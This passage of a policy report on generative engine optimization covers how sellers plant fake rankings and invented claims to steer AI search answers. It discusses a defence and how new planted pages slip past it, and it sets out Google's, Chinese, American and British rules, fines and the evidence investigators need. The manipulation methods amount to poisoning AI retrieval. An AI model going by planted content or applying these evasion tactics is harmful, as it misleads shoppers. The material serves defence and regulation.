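A platform that did nothing would leave *g<sub>d</sub>* equal to *g<sub>a</sub>* and get a positive score whenever manipulation worked, so the separate figures are more informative. In one shopping test, VCR reduced the rewritten pages' visibility by 14% and left sellers 2% above their starting point. Removing suspicious pages reduced the rewritten pages' visibility by 50% but left sellers 51% below their starting point. Direct ratings of quality also slightly favoured VCR. The rewritten pages scored 0.760 under VCR and 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences, while the answers scored 0.520 under VCR and 0.506 to 0.515 under the others.

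Xu and colleagues considered how sellers might exploit the reward. When sellers could create outside pages to support invented claims, many of those claims went undetected, so VCR trusts only the page's earlier version. When the researchers told the seller this rule, VCR's score fell but stayed higher than the score from simply warning the model.

Trusting the earlier version is unreliable because the seller usually wrote that too. Tarn could put its invented hospital trial in the first version and be rewarded later for making it more prominent. New pages are a bigger problem. VCR multiplies its suspicion score by the size of the latest edit, which it treats as zero if it has no record of an edit. A newly planted article therefore gets no reward or penalty, and can rank above an honest page that someone has just revised. Most of the campaigns described earlier consisted of new articles.

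The model also assumes one platform and one group of sellers. On the real web, a page competes on several AI search systems at once. If only one of them rewards supported facts, a seller may still earn more by writing for the others.

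## Deciding whether a detected case breaks a rule, and what proof that takes

A search provider can demote a page because it looks suspicious, but a regulator that wants to fine a seller, or a newspaper that wants to name one, has to identify the rule the seller broke and prove the facts that rule depends on. Google's policy depends mainly on why the page exists. Advertising law depends on whether readers can tell that the page is an advertisement, and bans on fake reviews depend on whether the praise is based on a real customer's experience.

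### The rules in late 2026

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported on May 15 that Google had reworded its search spam policy to clarify that it covers AI answers. Google now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. The policy applies to any page that appears in Google's web results, and the penalty is a lower ranking or removal. It is company policy, not law, and doesn't cover other companies' assistants. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, a spam update that began in June enforces it.

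Since May 2023, China's internet advertising rules have required advertisements to be recognisable as such. Publishers must prominently mark an article as an advertisement if it is presented as a review, a shared experience or general advice and includes a way to buy the product. False claims come under the Advertising Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which also bind sellers. In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026) argues that these existing rules can regulate GEO and proposes judging it by truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality.

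The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also ran a four-month campaign against AI abuses in 2026. Its notice, which appears in English in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. It also targets people who sell poisoning tools or tutorials, and AI services that don't cross-check their sources or show links to them. The campaign set priorities for enforcing existing duties and did not define the line between honest and malicious GEO. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that authorities removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps in what is probably the same campaign. Those totals also cover violent material and impersonation, so they don't measure action against GEO.

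The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It forbids businesses to write or sell reviews attributed to customers who do not exist or never used the product. A business also breaks the rule if it buys such reviews of its own products when it knew or should have known that they were false. The rule also forbids a company to present a review site it controls as independent. It covers agencies that write or sell fake reviews as well as the clients that buy them, but not a site that merely hosts what customers post.

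Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive. The ban covers businesses that commission fake reviews or offer to supply them, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Neither the British ban nor the American rule mentions AI answers, but a fake review breaks both whether a shopper or a chatbot reads it.

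### One ranked article under different facts

Suppose a news portal publishes "The ten best health bands for older people", which ranks the Tarn band first. Tarn paid an agency to place the article, which mentions no sponsor. The table starts with a version in which everything the article says about the bands is true, then changes one fact at a time.

| Version of the article | Google's spam policy | China | United States | United Kingdom |
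|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, payment hidden | Depends on its links and on why the portal hosts it | Breaks the duty to make advertisements recognisable | Deceptive advertising, but not a fake review | Banned as paid promotion posing as editorial |
| True, payment disclosed | Same as above | Lawful, with limits on "best" and "first" | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Payment hidden, customer reviews invented | Probably spam, because it deceives users | Also false publicity | Also breaks the fake-review rule | Also breaks the fake-review ban |
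| Payment hidden, band does not exist | Spam if it draws in buyers on false pretences | Also false advertising | Also deceptive, and any customer review is fake | Also misleading, and any customer review is fake |

The first column looks odd because Google doesn't treat payment itself as spam. A paid article breaks the policy if its links pass ranking credit to the seller, but the publisher can avoid this by adding a "sponsored" attribute to the links. Readers don't see that attribute because it is in the page's code, so the article could comply with Google's rule on links and still break advertising law. A visible disclosure tells readers about the payment but doesn't stop the links from passing ranking credit.

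Google would also consider why the portal hosts the article, because its site reputation policy applies when a site publishes someone else's content mainly to use the site's established ranking. Google's reviewers look at whether the article names its author, matches the rest of the site and appears elsewhere in nearly identical form, but no single factor is decisive. Google may demote or remove the page for searchers outside the European Economic Area, but may only rank that part of the site separately for searchers inside it.

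Even a true ranking can be unlawful in China. In June 2026, the market regulator issued guidance on advertisements that quote outside data. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. Under the guidance, an advertiser can't rely on the exemption for factual "first" or "best" claims if the claim covers an area smaller than a province or a category narrower than the official industry classifications. "First in sales among bands for the over-70s in Shenzhen" would be too narrow in both area and category, even if Tarn's sales figures were accurate.

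The American rule covers consumer and celebrity testimonials, so it fits invented experts less well than invented customers. If the article quoted a cardiologist who doesn't exist, the general ban on deceptive advertising would be the better basis for a case. If Tarn secretly owned the portal, the clause on company-controlled review sites would apply, even if the portal had no invented reviews.

### Fines against GEO firms

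Chinese regulators have fined at least two GEO companies. In June 2026, the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had claimed a score of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a client renewal rate of 99%. It had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising and spread them through media intermediaries to improve its position in AI search. The company responded that the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

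Shenzhen's regulator fined another small provider the same amount, according to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉"虚假宣传"，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026). The company had tested chatbots to learn what they tended to cite, then published invented industry scores on several social platforms, which the regulator treated as false publicity.

The fines are small for this trade. Caixin Global reports that vendors charge listed companies about 50,000 yuan a quarter to shape what chatbots tell investors about their earnings, so one client's quarterly fee would cover either fine. Neither fine was against a company that had hired an agency, so they are little guide to what would happen to Tarn.

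### Proving that a claim is false

An outsider can often prove a claim false from public records. Baifu's office displayed six plaques with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry". Officials looked up the organisations named on them and found none was legally registered. Anyone with a photograph of the plaques could have made the same check. The company's list of 20 successful projects was harder to check. Officials questioned the company and found that it had provided the service to only 27 businesses, four of them without a formal contract, and had no evidence for its claims about their AI rankings.

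Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, who study competition law at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that a Chinese regulator can establish false publicity without showing that a chatbot cited the claim or that anyone was misled. On their reading, repeated tests of the chatbot matter mainly for judging how far the claim spread and how large the penalty should be. This makes a false ranking much easier to penalise than the variability of AI answers might suggest, because an investigator can make the case with the article and proof that the ranking is invented, even if the chatbot has stopped repeating it.

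A charge that the seller disrupted the AI search system itself requires more proof than a charge of false publicity. Chen and Zhu say that a chatbot's use of a false source doesn't by itself prove interference with the service in the legal sense. The regulator would have to show what technical means the seller used and what effect they had, and a single answer wouldn't be enough. IT之家 says the Beijing regulator considered that Baifu's invented figures had disrupted AI search products. By Chen and Zhu's standard, that would be hard to prove from the figures alone, so false publicity is the safer charge.

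The hardest cases involve claims that are each true but misleading together. An agency could publish 40 accurate articles about Tarn's battery life and never mention that its pulse readings are poor. Chen and Zhu think this can amount to deception, but they concede that it is unsettled how to judge the overall impression and link it to the chatbot's answers. Zhao Binghao, a law professor interviewed by Caixin Global, goes further, saying that Chinese law is unclear about the definition of GEO abuse, liability and penalties. The two fines suggest that he is too pessimistic about invented rankings, though he seems right about claims that are true but selective.

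### Proving payment, coordination and knowledge

Payment is much harder to prove from outside. An affiliate link or a "sponsored" attribute reveals a commercial tie, but a covert placement is unlikely to have either. The proof is in contracts, invoices, bank transfers and messages between the client, the agency and the publisher. These records can also disappear. Baifu gave officials the messages and transfers for two plaques it bought in 2026, but could no longer produce the transfer records for four from 2024.

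A test purchase, like the Fudan team's $14 order, proves what one vendor does for money, but not that Tarn was a customer, even if Tarn articles appear on the same accounts. To prove that, an investigator needs evidence of Tarn's order or payment, a witness, or an admission. Chen and Zhu want sellers and GEO firms to record what they produced and when and where they placed it. They want content platforms and AI providers to keep the records they control.

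Outsiders can see some signs of coordination, but the strongest evidence is in the platforms' private records. Coordination usually isn't an offence in itself, and Chen and Zhu say that frequent posting doesn't create a presumption of illegality. Coordination matters more under Google's rule on scaled content abuse, which covers making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. In a legal case, evidence of coordination mainly helps show where to look for the payment and whether a false claim was a mistake or part of a plan.

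Standards also differ on what a company must have known to be held responsible. In the United States, a business that buys fake reviews of its product is liable if it should have known they were fake. Chen and Zhu would hold a Chinese client mainly responsible if it ordered the fabrication or knowingly let it continue, while an agency that invented the data could be liable on its own. In an interview with the World Internet Conference, the lawyer Liao Huaixue says regulators give limited weight to a brand's claim of ignorance because the brand started the work and benefits from it.

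Suppose the Tarn article cites a hospital trial that never took place. The published page doesn't show whether Tarn approved that claim. If Tarn approved a draft that included it, the approval is strong evidence that Tarn knew the claim was false, since a company knows whether its own product was in a trial. If the agency added the claim later and never showed Tarn the text, the case is strong against the agency but weaker against Tarn.

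American and British civil cases generally require proof that a fact is more likely than not. A detector's flag on an already suspicious page can meet that standard for whether someone optimized the page, but it can't establish whether Tarn paid for it or whether a claim is false, which a court would have to decide.

Investigators must also follow Google's spam policy, which forbids automated queries without permission, so a program that puts the same question to Google Search a thousand times may break it. They can avoid this problem by using the paid interfaces that AI companies offer to software developers. Wen and colleagues estimate that 10,000 searches with written answers would cost $73 with Gemini 3 Flash and $325 with GPT-5.4. Answers from these interfaces may differ from those in the public product, so it is worth saving some of the public product's answers by hand too.

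### The case for disclosure inside the answer

If Tarn's article says "sponsored" at the top, a chatbot summarising the ranking below it can drop the label and keep the recommendation, so the shopper may never see the disclosure. Wen and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that AI search systems should therefore show commercial ties in the answer itself. They want American disclosure rules, which require clear labels on paid advertisements, to extend to these systems.

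The proposed label would appear only when a commercial source is among the pages the model read, or supports an important claim. To limit false alarms, it would rely on clear signals such as affiliate links, sponsorship markup and funding data. It would also include a note that a commercial tie doesn't make the information wrong.

These signals come mostly from sellers who have already disclosed something, so a label based on them would mark Tarn's honest advertisement and leave a rival's secret placement looking independent. Wen and colleagues warn that covert promotion can outperform open advertising, and the label could increase that advantage. They also want platforms to demote or exclude sources of undisclosed influence, which would help only where someone can prove the payment. He Yanzhe of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told the World Internet Conference that labelling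 commercial content poses no technical difficulty. That is true of advertising the chatbot's owner sells, but labelling placements the owner doesn't know about is much harder.

Wen and colleagues are also concerned about concentration. When millions of people rely on a few AI search systems, a small change in which pages the systems retrieve can redirect a great deal of attention, and an excluded seller can't see why it was left out. They want users to be able to see why the system chose its sources and switch to an alternative set, and they want regulators to require a general account of how pages qualify. They don't propose capping any brand's or website's share of answers.

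To show how sensitive the systems are, they reworded 30 questions slightly and compared the websites cited. The cited websites changed for 83% of the questions with GPT-5.4 and for all of them with three Gemini models. But they compared each question only with its rewording. Citations also vary when the same question is repeated, so much of the change may have nothing to do with the wording. The result still supports their point that users see only one of many possible selections, but it doesn't show that a small edit by a seller would have the same effect.

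Wen and colleagues argue that links are not enough for users to challenge an answer, because they show what the system selected but not what it left out. Disclosure would still be needed with better filters, because a filter for accuracy can remove false claims but not a truthful article that somebody secretly paid for.

### GEO as ordinary marketing

Small companies have a reasonable argument for GEO. Beijing Youth Daily reports that lesser-known brands can't afford large advertising campaigns and have so little published about them that chatbots rarely mention them unaided. Being left out also matters more than it used to. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked an ordinary Google result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. A shopper who reads only the summary never sees a small brand that appears only in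 the results below it. If the law treated every attempt to influence an AI answer as manipulation, it would mostly protect companies that are already well known.

A theoretical study described in CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* supports part of this argument. Liao Chenxi and two colleagues modelled a seller that can publish favourable "synthetic" content, a chatbot that recommends products based on what it reads, and buyers who check the product for themselves. In the model, such content helped buyers discover more products, including good ones, when the weaker products were of moderate quality, so a complete ban could leave buyers worse off. Allowing the content harmed buyers when the weaker products were very poor.

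The model depends on buyers being able to judge quality after the chatbot has made its suggestion. Buyers can plausibly do this for a coffee machine with thousands of owners, but much less so for a blood-pressure monitor, which can be wrong for months without the user noticing. The school is also too generous in how it distinguishes synthetic content from fake reviews. One of its examples is a company that posts a question on a forum and recommends its own product from a second account. If the second account poses as a satisfied customer, the recommendation is a fake review under the American and British rules.

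These rules still allow Tarn to publish real test results under its own name, ask customers for honest reviews or pay for a labelled article. Small firms' strongest objection is that this may not be enough against rivals who cheat, particularly when the typical fine is small enough to treat as a marketing expense. That is a reason to enforce the rules against those rivals rather than relax them.

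Small firms are also the agencies' customers, and can lose money on a promise nobody can keep. 古 describes packages costing from 9.9 yuan to several thousand that offer a place among a chatbot's top recommendations, although the answer can change with the model, the wording of the question or the account. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, reports that China now has GEO standards covering performance measures, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation. The standards are voluntary, so a small firm would need to include them in its contract to hold an agency to them.
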